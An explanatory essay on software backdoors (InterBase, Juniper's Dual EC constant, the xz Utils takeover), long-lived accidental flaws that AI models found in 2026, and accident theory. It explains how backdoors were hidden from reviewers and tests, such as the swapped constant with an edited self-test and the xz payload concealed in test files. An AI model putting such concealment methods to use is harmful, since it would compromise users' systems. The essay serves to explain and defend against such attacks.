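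The engineers of the database program InterBase built in an account with the username "politically" and the password "correct", which could open every InterBase database. Customers could neither change the password nor delete the account, according to *Interbase Server Contains Compiled-in Back Door Account* (2001), an advisory from CERT/CC, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. If InterBase was running with an administrator's privileges, an intruder could also overwrite any file on the machine. *Security hole found in Borland database* (Shankland, 2001) lists Motorola, Nokia, Boeing and the Boston Stock Exchange among the program's users.

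Borland published InterBase's source code in July 2000. On 18 December, a programmer from Firebird, a project developing its own version of InterBase, found the backdoor account. CERT/CC announced it on 10 January 2001, and within days people reported scans for vulnerable machines.

If Borland added the account in 1994, it lasted between six and seven years. Wysopal and Eng say it lasted more than seven years, and *Backdoor in Borland InterBase* (Greenbaum, 2001) dates the account to 1992.

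The password to the backdoor account in Borland's InterBase database server appeared as plain text in the program that customers received, and CERT/CC called it easy to locate. CERT/CC's *Borland/Inprise Interbase SQL database server contains backdoor superuser account with known password* (2001) lists ten source files that refer to the account by its internal name, LOCKSMITH. Borland's programmers must have come across the account often. They probably saw it as a normal part of the program, because one component needed it to communicate with another. Customers would have had more reason to object, but they couldn't read the source code.

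The InterBase case seems to support publishing source code, as do some of the other detection times Wysopal and Eng collected. People found a backdoor in TCP Wrappers, a network security tool, within 12 hours, and one in the blogging software WordPress within a week. A built-in password in the shopping program Cart32 lasted more than five years. But the WordPress developers also had a clean original to compare with the altered files, because the intruder had changed them on a download server. InterBase had no clean original, and five months passed after its source was published before anyone reported the backdoor account.

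Schneier points out that publication does not guarantee that anyone will find a flaw, and that the first person to find this one could have been a criminal. He adds that nobody could tell whether intruders had already used the account. CERT/CC had received no reports of such use, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, since an intruder would have logged in with a valid username and password.

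### Juniper's random numbers

A customer could have found the backdoor password in InterBase by searching the software for suspicious text. The backdoor in ScreenOS, which runs on Juniper Networks' network security devices, was harder to spot because it was a number that looked like any other random number.

Companies use these devices to set up virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices or employees. The encryption depends on numbers that outsiders can't predict. A device produces them with a generator that stores a secret number, called its state, and uses it to calculate each output and then the next state. Anyone who discovers the state can predict all later outputs and use them to work out the encryption keys.

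One such generator is Dual EC, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed and the standards agency NIST adopted. It uses two public constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on a type of curve. There is a way to multiply a point by a whole number to get another point, but if someone is given only the two points, working out the number is practically impossible. When the state is *s*, the generator:

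- calculates *sQ* and outputs most of its horizontal coordinate,
- calculates *sP* and uses its horizontal coordinate as the next state.

Now suppose that whoever chose *Q* knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Then

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The output reveals nearly all of *sQ*. An observer who knows *d* can multiply *sQ* by *d* to get *sP*, and therefore the next state, without learning *s*. The output leaves out two bytes of the coordinate, so the observer has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. As far as is publicly known, the output is useless to an observer without *d*. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this weakness in 2007.

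Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS in 2008. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had designed the weakness deliberately, and NIST stopped recommending the generator. Juniper told customers that ScreenOS was protected because it used its own *Q* and passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, X9.31, so that outsiders never saw the raw numbers.

Using a different *Q* helps only if nobody knows the matching *d*, and Juniper has never shown how it chose its *Q*. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, worked backwards from the machine code of dozens of ScreenOS versions and found that the second generator never ran. A shared counter had disabled it:

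1. The main routine set the counter to 0 and called another routine to get fresh numbers from Dual EC.
2. The second routine put 32 bytes of raw Dual EC output in a shared area of memory. It used the same counter for its own work and left it at 32.
3. Back in the main routine, a loop was supposed to replace those bytes with X9.31 output, and to continue for as long as the counter was 31 or less. Since the counter was already at 32, the loop never started.
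4. The rest of ScreenOS took its random numbers from the shared memory, which still held the raw Dual EC output.

In the previous version, the main routine had its own counter, so this couldn't happen. The 2008 release also made the device fetch new Dual EC numbers for every request, where the older design refreshed X9.31 only once every 10,000 requests. It also lengthened a random number that the device sends at the start of each VPN connection, from 20 bytes to 32. An observer needs about 26 bytes to recover the state, so the old length would have prevented the attack.

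Checkoway and colleagues tested their analysis by buying a Juniper device, installing a *Q* whose *d* they knew, and decrypting its VPN connections. They needed only the recorded traffic of each connection to decrypt it.

Juniper's own engineers appear to have made the 2008 changes. PCrisk's *New Investigations Shed Light on the Juniper Attacks* quotes a Bloomberg investigation in which Juniper employees said the Pentagon had made the use of Dual EC a condition of some future contracts. This would explain why Juniper adopted the generator despite some engineers' concerns, but not why the counter was shared, which may have been a mistake or a deliberate change made to look like one.

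In 2012, someone gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced *Q* with a different point, presumably one whose *d* they knew. They also changed the expected answer in the generator's self-test so the test would still pass. PCrisk reports that documents obtained by Bloomberg blame a Chinese state-sponsored group called APT5. By April 2013, someone had also added a fixed password that gave administrator access. Juniper announced in December 2015 that an internal code review had found unauthorised code. The Star's *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021) lists telecommunications companies and US military agencies among the customers whose communications may have been exposed.

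Testing the output could not have revealed the new *Q*, because the numbers looked as random as before to anyone without *d*. A laboratory had certified ScreenOS as using X9.31 without noticing that the X9.31 generator never ran. Checkoway and colleagues write that several experienced researchers already suspected a bug in the main routine but missed the shared counter in the code until the researcher Willem Pinckaers pointed it out.

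A tool that records which lines of code run during a test might have shown that the loop was never used. The cryptographer Matthew Green, a co-author of the Juniper study, suggests on his blog Cryptography Engineering that Juniper could have calculated *Q* from an ordinary English phrase using a published method. Outsiders could then have repeated the calculation and been confident that nobody had chosen *Q* to match a known *d*. Juniper's first repair only restored its original *Q*. The company agreed to remove Dual EC after the press covered the researchers' findings.

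### Access built for authorised users

Some governments want technology companies to let police with a court order read encrypted messages. Specialists call this exceptional access. In 1993, for example, the NSA introduced Clipper, an encryption system that let the US government recover the keys. The NSA calls an entry point that only it can use NOBUS, short for "nobody but us".

The Juniper intruders used a key of their own, whereas critics of exceptional access have mostly worried that someone might steal the government's. Dual EC had made it possible for a secret key to ScreenOS to exist, whether or not anyone knew the original *d*, and the intruders changed the software to work with theirs. Checkoway and colleagues argue that an attacker who starts with a program that has no such mechanism would usually have to make much larger changes, which someone would be more likely to notice.

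The existing mechanism seems to have made the more valuable attack much easier to hide. A supporter of exceptional access could argue that the real failure was Juniper's poor protection of its source code, since intruders who can change a company's code can plant whatever they like. Someone did add an administrator password to ScreenOS, but that password was text that reviewers could search for, and an intruder had to connect to a device to use it. The new *Q* let the intruders decrypt recorded traffic without connecting, and the device behaved exactly as before.

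The reply is stronger if the access system is better guarded than ScreenOS was. A company could keep a signed record of the correct constant on separate machines and compare every release with it. Juniper's self-test did a similar check, but Juniper stored the expected answer in the same source code, where the intruders could change it too. One case can't prove that safe exceptional access is impossible, but it does show that a proposal has to protect both the key and the constant that determines whose key works. Checkoway and colleagues want anyone proposing such a system to show that nobody could subvert it in this way.

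### xz Utils

Unlike the Juniper intruders, the attacker who targeted xz Utils, a widely used set of file-compression programs, had permission to change the code. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (research!rsc, 2024), also by Cox, reconstructs how this happened.

Lasse Collin maintained xz Utils as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements. The following spring, other people complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand the project over. These people were probably invented to help Tan, as their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a new version for the first time.

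Tan added the backdoor in February 2024, in two parts. The main part was machine code hidden in compressed files that were supposedly for testing. The project had many files like this, and its documentation had long described them as handmade, with no readable source. The second part was a script that extracted the hidden code and built it into the program. Tan left this script out of the public source code and put it only in the release packages that Linux distributors download. Release packages normally contain some extra files, so the difference did not look suspicious.

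The xz backdoor targeted OpenSSH, a program administrators use to log in to computers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use xz itself, but several Linux distributors had modified OpenSSH in a way that loaded part of xz. The backdoor replaced a function that OpenSSH calls to check a user's key, so the attacker could run commands without logging in. Solar Designer (2024), in a follow-up on a security mailing list, quotes an analyst who found that the commands had to carry valid digital signatures. This meant a tester would have had practically no chance of triggering the backdoor, and other intruders couldn't use it. The backdoor also stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools.

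Andres Freund, a programmer who says he is not a security researcher, found the backdoor in xz after noticing that logins on a test version of Debian Linux were using a surprising amount of processing power (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). A failed login took 0.807 seconds with the new version of xz, compared with 0.299 seconds normally. Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, had also given warnings. The delay came from the backdoor searching through the program's tables in memory for the function it was designed to replace.

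Tan already knew about the Valgrind warnings. Engineers at Red Hat, a Linux company, began seeing them on 4 March. Within days Tan published a false explanation and then a new version of the backdoor that avoided the warnings. But the new version still slowed logins, and Freund notified Linux distributors on 28 March. By then the attacker had spent almost two and a half years on the project, but the backdoor had existed for only five weeks and had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux.

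Reproducible builds alone would not have caught the xz backdoor, because anyone who built xz from Tan's release package would have got the same backdoored program. Comparing the package with the public source code would have revealed the altered script, but someone would have had to pick it out from the legitimate extra files. One distributor, Arch Linux, switched to building xz directly from the public source on the day Freund reported the backdoor. This excludes any script that exists only in the package, but a trusted maintainer could still try to hide a malicious script in the public source.

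Another defence is to reduce how many programs load each other's code. In late February 2024, a developer proposed a change that would have stopped OpenSSH from loading xz on the affected systems. The change would apparently have disabled the backdoor, and one security researcher suspects that the proposal made the attacker hurry. According to Solar Designer, OpenSSH's developers later removed the need for the distributors' modification. Neither change reduces the pressure on volunteers like Collin. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript software projects, reported that strangers had sent similar emails asking to take over one of its projects. The foundation refused, and said it had seen the same pattern at two projects outside the foundation.

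### What gave them away

| Case | Where the backdoor was | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multics | Machine code | At least a year | An odd error during an audit |
| Thompson's compiler | The compiler's machine code | Unknown | The compiler kept growing |
| InterBase | Source code | Six to seven years | A programmer working on the published source |
| Juniper | One constant | Over three years | An internal code review |
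| xz Utils | Test files and a release script | Five weeks | Slow logins and memory errors |

In three of the five cases, a side effect exposed the backdoor. Each was a mistake that a more careful maker might have avoided. InterBase's account and Juniper's altered constant caused no visible trouble, and both lasted for years until someone looked at the code. Juniper never explained what led to its review, though, so an employee may have noticed something odd first.

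Known cases can overstate how often backdoors have noticeable side effects, because those that do are easier to find. Suppose that 100 backdoors exist and 20 of them have noticeable side effects. If people find 90 percent of those 20 but only 10 percent of the other 80, they will know about 26 backdoors, 18 of which have side effects. That is about 70 percent of the known backdoors, compared with 20 percent of all backdoors. Of the 74 that remain unknown, 72 will have no noticeable side effects.

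Nobody knows how many backdoors exist, because nobody can count the ones that haven't been found. Wysopal and Eng cite a 2007 study that found unwanted code, such as backdoors, in 23 of 100 randomly chosen software packages. That count includes only what the researchers' tools and manual checks could detect. On research!rsc, Cox more hopefully observes that people run enormous amounts of software that nobody has checked, and usually nothing bad happens. This is some evidence that destructive backdoors are rare, but it is weaker evidence about backdoors for spying, whose owners have good reason to avoid causing visible harm.

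Intruders can also add backdoors to devices already in use, where a review of the manufacturer's source code would not find them. In March 2025, the security company Mandiant described an espionage group that had done this to Juniper routers running outdated software. According to The Record, the group was trying to keep long-term access without being noticed, and had moved on from devices at the edge of networks to the routers inside them, including those of internet providers. Mandiant advised owners to upgrade the outdated routers.

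## Why do accidental flaws survive decades of expert review?

Accidental flaws can outlast backdoors even though nobody is trying to hide them. The InterBase backdoor account lasted six or seven years before a programmer came across it. In 2026, AI models found accidental flaws that had been in widely used software for 18, 23 and 27 years. Anyone could have read the code, and specialists had checked much of it many times.

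### A wrong length in server firmware

When someone switches on a computer, its firmware runs first and loads the operating system. Most hardware makers build their firmware from EDK II, open-source code that the TianoCore project maintains. Companies with many servers often have them load the operating system over a network instead of from a disk. In 2026, Google and the AI company Anthropic each found that EDK II miscalculated a length if an unusually long error message arrived during this step. An attacker who could reach the machine at that moment could crash it, or take control of it if they knew exactly which firmware it ran. In a laboratory, Google's researchers used the flaw to get past Secure Boot, which is meant to stop a computer from loading unauthorised software.

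The history of the flaw, CVE-2026-97631, comes mostly from The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). The dates of the fixes also draw on AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | The faulty calculation enters EDK II |
| November 2010 | New code carries it into the part that handles IPv6, a newer version of the internet's basic protocol |
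| Mid-2023 | The package containing it no longer has a designated maintainer |
| January 2024 | Researchers disclose nine other flaws in the same package |
| May 2026 | Google's AI pipeline finds the flaw |
| Early September 2026 | An unreleased Anthropic model finds it independently |
| 15 October 2026 | TianoCore adds a fix to the EDK II code |
| 22 October 2026 | TianoCore publishes a warning and rates the flaw 9.5 out of 10 |
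| 11–13 November 2026 | The server maker HPE dates its corrected firmware |

Over those 18 years, programmers revised the code four times, auditors reviewed it, and automated testing projects targeted it, according to an Anthropic statement reported in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026). The nine flaws from January 2024 were all in the package's IPv6 code, so the people who found them were working very near this one and apparently missed it.

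Before an engineer saw the results, Google's pipeline cross-checked possible flaws, removed duplicates and tested whether an attacker could reach the code. Anthropic's model had only the source code, with no crash reports or testing tools to narrow the search. Faisal writes that the model analyzed the effect of an abnormally large error message, a case that human reviewers tend to overlook.

### The PHP flaws

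About 70 percent of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers patched flaws that let an attacker take over a web server without a password. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari et al., 2026) describes four exploitable bugs, which the official records group under two numbers. All four come from how PHP recovers when a request ends in a fatal error.

Tzadik and colleagues at the security company Wiz say the underlying flaws had existed for decades. The oldest affected version they name, PHP 5.4, came out in 2012, so the documented age is closer to 14 years. Exploiting the flaws took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps", near the limit of what human researchers could manage. With help from AI models, the Wiz researchers could build working attacks and adapt them to several programs within hours.

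One flaw may have survived even after people noticed it, because nobody could show that it was dangerous. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* refers to a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers, and the two years presumably count from when someone first noticed it.

### Why reviews and tests miss them

When a programmer changes a program, a colleague usually reviews the changed lines and a few around them. Reviewers of the four revisions to the EDK II code could therefore have found the flaw only if they looked beyond what had changed. The calculation also worked for messages of ordinary length, so they would have had to consider a length that hardly ever occurs, and nothing in the code would have prompted them to.

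Some flaws are not visible in any single part. In one PHP flaw, a failed request leaves behind damaged data that causes harm when a later request uses it. A reviewer could read the code for either step and find nothing obviously wrong.

Automated testing has a similar difficulty. The usual method, fuzzing, feeds a program enormous numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. It works well when one bad input is enough to trigger the flaw. But if a flaw appears only when three unrelated conditions hold, and a random test meets each of them one time in a thousand, all three will hold in only one test in a billion. Many fuzzers also restart the program for every input, so they can't reach a flaw that needs two requests in a row.

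People also trust old code because it has worked for so long. This is partly justified, since users and reviewers have had years to find its faults. But long service is evidence only about the conditions the code has already run under. Ariane 4's alignment routine, for example, failed when engineers reused it on Ariane 5. A reviewer with only a week will sensibly look at last month's code first, and if every reviewer does this every year, nobody reviews the old code.

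The firmware flaw was already 15 years old when its package lost its maintainer in 2023. The lack of a maintainer therefore can't explain why nobody noticed the flaw before then, though it may have made discovery less likely afterward. In February 2026, TianoCore ranked the package as the most urgent of its packages without a maintainer.

Ownership matters more for flaws that someone has already found. *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, describes how researchers at the security firm ESET found 11 small startup programs, at least one from 2013, that people knew to be defective. Microsoft had never withdrawn the programs' digital signatures, so computers still trusted them. For 13 of Secure Boot's 14 years, anyone could use these forgotten programs to get around it.

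### Do many eyes find all bugs?

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), an essay on open-source software, that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He explained that with enough testers and developers, people will quickly pin down almost every problem, and someone will see how to fix it.

Wide use plausibly exposes bugs that cause trouble. If a program crashes once a week for a million people, some of them will report it, and one of the developers will probably recognise the cause. The EDK II flaw caused no trouble unless someone sent a message that ordinary networks almost never carry. Users had nothing to report, so only people who read the code or deliberately attacked it could have found the flaw.

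Having many readers also helps less than it seems to. If 20 people each have an independent 10 percent chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. But if all 20 assume that error messages are short, each has almost no chance of spotting a flaw that only a long message triggers, and 20 readers are hardly better than one.

The record is evidence against the strong version of Raymond's claim. Linux's source code is some of the most widely read in the world, yet *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's programming tool to find several remotely exploitable flaws in it. Carlini had never found one of that kind before. The developers of the operating system OpenBSD are known for auditing their code line by line, but it had a flaw for 27 years until another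 Anthropic model found it, according to Compare the Cloud's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview Found Critical Flaws*.

Publishing source code can help expose flaws, but only if someone examines it, as with InterBase. Anthropic's model could search EDK II's source code because TianoCore publishes it. Finding this flaw also required different assumptions from those of earlier reviewers.

### How long flaws live

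Famous cases are unusually old, so they are a poor guide to the typical flaw. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied OpenBSD more systematically. They followed 15 versions over seven and a half years and worked out when each reported vulnerability had entered the code. About 62 percent were already in the first version they studied. People reported these old flaws less often over time, so the old code was getting safer, but slowly. The median lifetime of these flaws was at least 2.6 years.

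A larger study by Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022), *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated that vulnerabilities remained in several open-source projects for an average of about four years. The average ranged from about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's web browser, to about seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Flaws remained for less time than ordinary code, which suggests people seek them out and remove them.

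The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution. If the average lifetime is *m* years, the share of flaws that survive at least *t* years is

e^(−*t*/*m*)

If flaws last four years on average, about 1.1 percent would last at least 18 years. With OpenSSL's average of seven years, about 7.6 percent would. A flaw as old as the one in EDK II is therefore unusual, but a project with thousands of flaws should have some that old even without any special failure of review.

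Both studies could count only the flaws that someone had found, so true lifetimes are probably longer. The 27-year-old flaw, for example, was in OpenBSD for most or all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but it could not appear in their data. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of flaws at repair had been rising. This is not necessarily bad news, because a successful search of old code would also raise the average by adding many very old flaws.

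### Will AI use up the old flaws?

Code that nobody changes gains no new flaws, so each repair leaves fewer to find. AI models have made the search much faster. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that one of Anthropic's models found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser in two weeks. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI, whose model helped find the PHP flaws, says AI found them before attackers did.

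It is harder to tell whether the supply of undiscovered flaws is nearly used up. Researchers can estimate how many remain by comparing two independent searches. If one finds 100 flaws in a program, the other finds 80, and 40 are the same, the second search found 40 percent of the flaws the first did. If it found the same share of all the flaws, the program has about 200. One shared flaw in EDK II is far too little for such an estimate. Models trained in similar ways may also find and miss the same flaws, which would make the remaining supply look smaller than it is.

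Programmers also keep adding new flaws. Suppose they add 100 a year to some large body of software, and each takes four years to find. About 400 undiscovered flaws will then exist at any time. If AI cuts the search to about five months, the number falls to 40 and stays there as long as programmers add flaws at the same rate. If owners then take six months to install each fix, working machines will contain another 50 flaws that have already been found. In this example, the delay in installing fixes contributes more risk than the undiscovered flaws do.

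Developers can also introduce fewer new flaws. The EDK II and PHP flaws were both errors in handling memory, which some programming languages largely prevent. Vander Stoep and Rebert (2024), in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source*, report that such errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, largely because developers wrote new code in safer languages. Mathematical proof can rule out some flaws more completely, but it takes more effort.

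Repairs are lagging behind discovery. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, more than half without that outside review, and knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. Some of the reports were only days old, so the share fixed should rise. But at least 28,000 possible flaws had been neither reviewed nor reported, and Anthropic says human checking limits the pace.

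A fix in the source code doesn't protect a machine until it is installed there. HPE's corrected firmware was dated four weeks after TianoCore's fix. Other makers' versions were still arriving on 1 December, nearly seven weeks after TianoCore's fix, and Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the rest could take months. Each maker has to build and test an update for each model, and then the owners have to restart servers that are supposed to stay on. The security company Eclypsium notes on its podcast that makers often bundle many changes into one firmware update, so an owner who wants a single fix also risks new compatibility problems. Some machines will never get a fix. The security company Binarly (2024) reported an almost six-year-old flaw in an Intel server product, and Intel replied that the product was too old to receive updates.

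Attackers can use this interval. By 2 December, exploit code for the EDK II flaw was reportedly available in three places, although ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reported no known attacks. Website owners could install the PHP patch much faster, and some services, including parts of Wikipedia, went offline until they were patched, according to Sabin's *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (2026). Even so, Booth's *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (2026) reports that within two days details had leaked and attempted attacks had surged.

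Attackers can also search for flaws themselves. Google and Anthropic found the same flaw about four months apart after everyone else had missed it for 18 years, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that others with similar tools could have found it. Complexity used to give some protection, because few people could turn a flaw like PHP's into an attack. Tzadik and colleagues think AI is removing that protection, and they expect that more variants of the PHP flaws remain.

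The hopeful view seems right about old code that someone still maintains and can update quickly, such as a web browser's. It is much less convincing about firmware, where finding flaws faster mostly lengthens the list of repairs that owners are waiting for. The EDK II case probably overstates the danger of waiting, since an attacker has to reach the machine during the seconds or minutes when it is starting over the network. Owners could also have avoided the flaw before anyone knew about it. After the nine earlier flaws in the same package, CERT/CC advised them to turn off network startup on machines that didn't use it.

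## Why can developers not list every scenario in advance?

The EDK II flaw depended on a single condition that a programmer could have thought of in 2008, an unusually long error message. Thinking of every condition that might matter is much harder. Conditions combine in too many ways to list, small faults interact, and engineers sometimes rely on theories that turn out to be wrong. People also put systems to new uses, and attackers look for whatever the designers left out. These are good reasons to think no list of scenarios is complete. A particular accident may still have been foreseeable, and a company that has just had one has an interest in saying it was not.

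### Too many combinations

Suppose 40 conditions affect how a system behaves, and each is either true or false. They can combine in 2^40 ways, or about 1.1 trillion. An engineer who considered one combination per second would need almost 35,000 years. A computer that tried a million per second would finish in under 13 days, but with 20 more conditions it would need about 36,500 years. Real systems have even more possible scenarios, because many conditions have more than two values and the order of events can matter. Ten events can happen in more than 3.6 million orders.

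Engineers don't always need to try every combination, though. If a flaw appears whenever two particular conditions hold, nine well-chosen tests can expose it, because together they cover every setting of every pair among the 40. One rule can also handle an enormous number of cases. For example, a program can reject any message too long for its memory without having a list of such messages.

So the numbers rule out a list that takes cases one at a time, but they don't make any particular case unforeseeable. Each of the 1.1 trillion combinations consists of conditions the engineers had already named. A harder problem is knowing which conditions belong among the 40. (There is also a mathematical limit, called undecidability, on what any program can work out about all other programs.)

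### Small faults that interact

In 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, moisture leaking from a blocked water filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cooling water. The backup valves were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that showed this. A relief valve then stuck, but another light indicated that it had worked. The operators couldn't make sense of the plant's condition in time to stop part of the core from melting.

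The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on this accident in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems where parts affect each other in ways operators do not expect and often can't see (interactive complexity), and where one event leads quickly to the next, with little time for anyone to step in (tight coupling). Perrow thought nuclear plants had both properties. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes a university as complex but loosely coupled, because the failure of its sociology department is unlikely to make its physics department fail.

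A made-up example shows why he considered these accidents inevitable. Suppose a billion different combinations of minor faults would each cause a disaster at a plant, and each combination has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in a given year. Engineers could reasonably dismiss any one of them. But if the combinations are independent, the chance that at least one occurs that year is about 63 percent, and preventing that one from recurring would leave 999,999,999 others.

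Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that complexity makes design errors more likely, but point out that Perrow's classification of industries predicts accidents badly. Perrow rated nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he rated as loosely coupled, has always been dangerous. Perrow conceded in his book that he might have partly inferred an industry's coupling from its accident rate, which would make his argument circular.

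Researchers also find it hard to agree on which accidents count as normal accidents. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), Perrow defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to be safe but failures still interact and spread. Perrow excludes the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima and the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, blaming them on management. Other researchers had listed Chernobyl and Bhopal as meeting the criteria. Perrow had predicted a major nuclear accident within a decade of 1984, and Chernobyl followed in 1986, but by this definition it does not support the theory of normal accidents.

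### When the theory is wrong

The accidents Perrow describes happen when ordinary faults combine in an unexpected way. John Downer, who also studies technological disasters, argues that an accident can be unforeseeable even if only one part fails, because engineers misunderstood that part.

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, was levelling off at 24,000 feet above Hawaii when an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore away. The escaping air swept a flight attendant to her death, and eight other people were seriously injured. The pilots landed on Maui.

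Boeing had designed the fuselage to survive a rupture. Metal straps divided the skin into panels about ten inches square. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to change direction, so that a small flap would open and let the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Boeing tested it by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, to imitate debris from a broken engine, and the skin opened in a flap as expected. Engineers also pressurised and depressurised part of a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights they planned for, without producing a major crack.

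That test fuselage was new, properly glued and dry. Flight 243's aircraft was 19 years old, had always operated in warm, salty air, and came from an early series in which the glue between overlapping sheets of metal often failed. Salt water crept between the sheets, and the rivets carried loads meant for the glue. Tiny cracks formed at many neighbouring rivet holes, then suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop.

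Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a technical assumption that proves wrong even though engineers had good reasons to hold it. More testing would not necessarily have helped, because engineers have to leave most of the world out of a test and use their existing theory to decide what to leave out. Boeing's engineers believed the number of flights was what mattered, so they repeated flights and left out age and salt. Downer expects such accidents mostly in innovative designs. Unlike Perrow's normal accidents, they are likely to recur until someone finds the cause, and they teach engineers something new.

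The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has published a history of the accident that makes it look less unforeseeable. By the time of the flight, according to FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, the industry had received several warnings:

- In 1970, airlines reported corrosion in the glued joints.
- In 1972, Boeing stopped using that joint on new aircraft.
- From 1974, there were reports that the straps meant to stop cracks were coming unglued.
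- By 1987, cracks had appeared at four joints on aircraft in service. Boeing advised airlines to inspect all the similar joints, but the FAA ordered inspections of only two.

The joint that failed on Flight 243 was not one of those two, although cracks had already appeared in the matching joint on the right side of other aircraft. An FAA employee testified that the agency had considered both which joints were most likely to crack and how much work the inspections would take. Boeing had warned Aloha about the deteriorated condition of its most heavily used 737s, but the FAA's inspector could not get access to those findings. In *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the damage.

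An inspector could have prevented the accident by looking for cracks in the joint and reporting them, without predicting that the cracks would suddenly join. Downer writes that the accident was neither preventable nor foreseeable, but this seems right only about the sudden joining, which tests and years of service had appeared to rule out.

### New uses and opponents

Aloha also flew its 737s in a way that Boeing had not anticipated in its maintenance advice. Its flights between islands averaged about 24 minutes. Fuselage cracks grow mainly with the number of flights, because the cabin is pressurised once on each. Aloha did its heaviest inspections every 15,000 flying hours, more often than the 20,000 Boeing recommended, but it made about twice as many flights per hour as Boeing had assumed. Its aircraft therefore made about 50% more flights between inspections than Boeing's advice allowed.

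A system can also change without anyone deciding to change it as a whole. In August 2019, a lightning strike led to a power cut that affected more than a million users in England and disrupted railways, hospitals and water supplies. Judge, Elahi and colleagues explain in *Beyond the limits of knowledge* that many small generators had joined local networks over the previous decade, while some operating practices and software still assumed that power came from a few large stations. The grid may have lost more power from the small generators that shut down than from the two large stations that did.

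A column on software safety in Communications of the ACM claims that almost all accidents occur after some type of change. This is weaker evidence that change causes accidents than it sounds, because systems change constantly and most days without an accident also follow a change. Cook suggests in *How Complex Systems Fail* that a good safety record encourages people to introduce new technology that removes small, frequent failures but may cause rare, large ones that take years to appear.

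An incomplete list is even more dangerous when someone is attacking the system, because an attacker can search for a combination the designers missed and set it up on purpose, even if it would rarely occur by chance. Attackers can also change things the designers assumed were fixed, as the thief did by draining the hotel safe's battery. Designers can block whole categories of input with one rule, but only if they realise that an attacker controls that input.

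### Operations that rarely fail

Some very dangerous work goes surprisingly well, given that nobody can list every danger. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying what they called high-reliability organisations, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites Navy figures showing that 776 naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015.

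When an aircraft lands on a carrier, cables across the deck catch it, and crew members must set four machines to suit its weight and speed. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, who wrote *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), were aboard the USS Enterprise for its 250,000th such landing. By then, crews had made about a million settings, and no recorded error had led to the loss of an aircraft. Up to a dozen people might listen as the settings were called out, the experienced ones mostly for departures from the routine. Even the most junior person on deck had a duty to stop flights if something looked wrong, and faced no penalty for a false alarm.

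A crew that knows what normal operation looks like can react to a problem nobody predicted, which is a serious objection to the pessimists' view. The psychologist Karl Weick later described the habits that make this possible, including a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to accept simple explanations.

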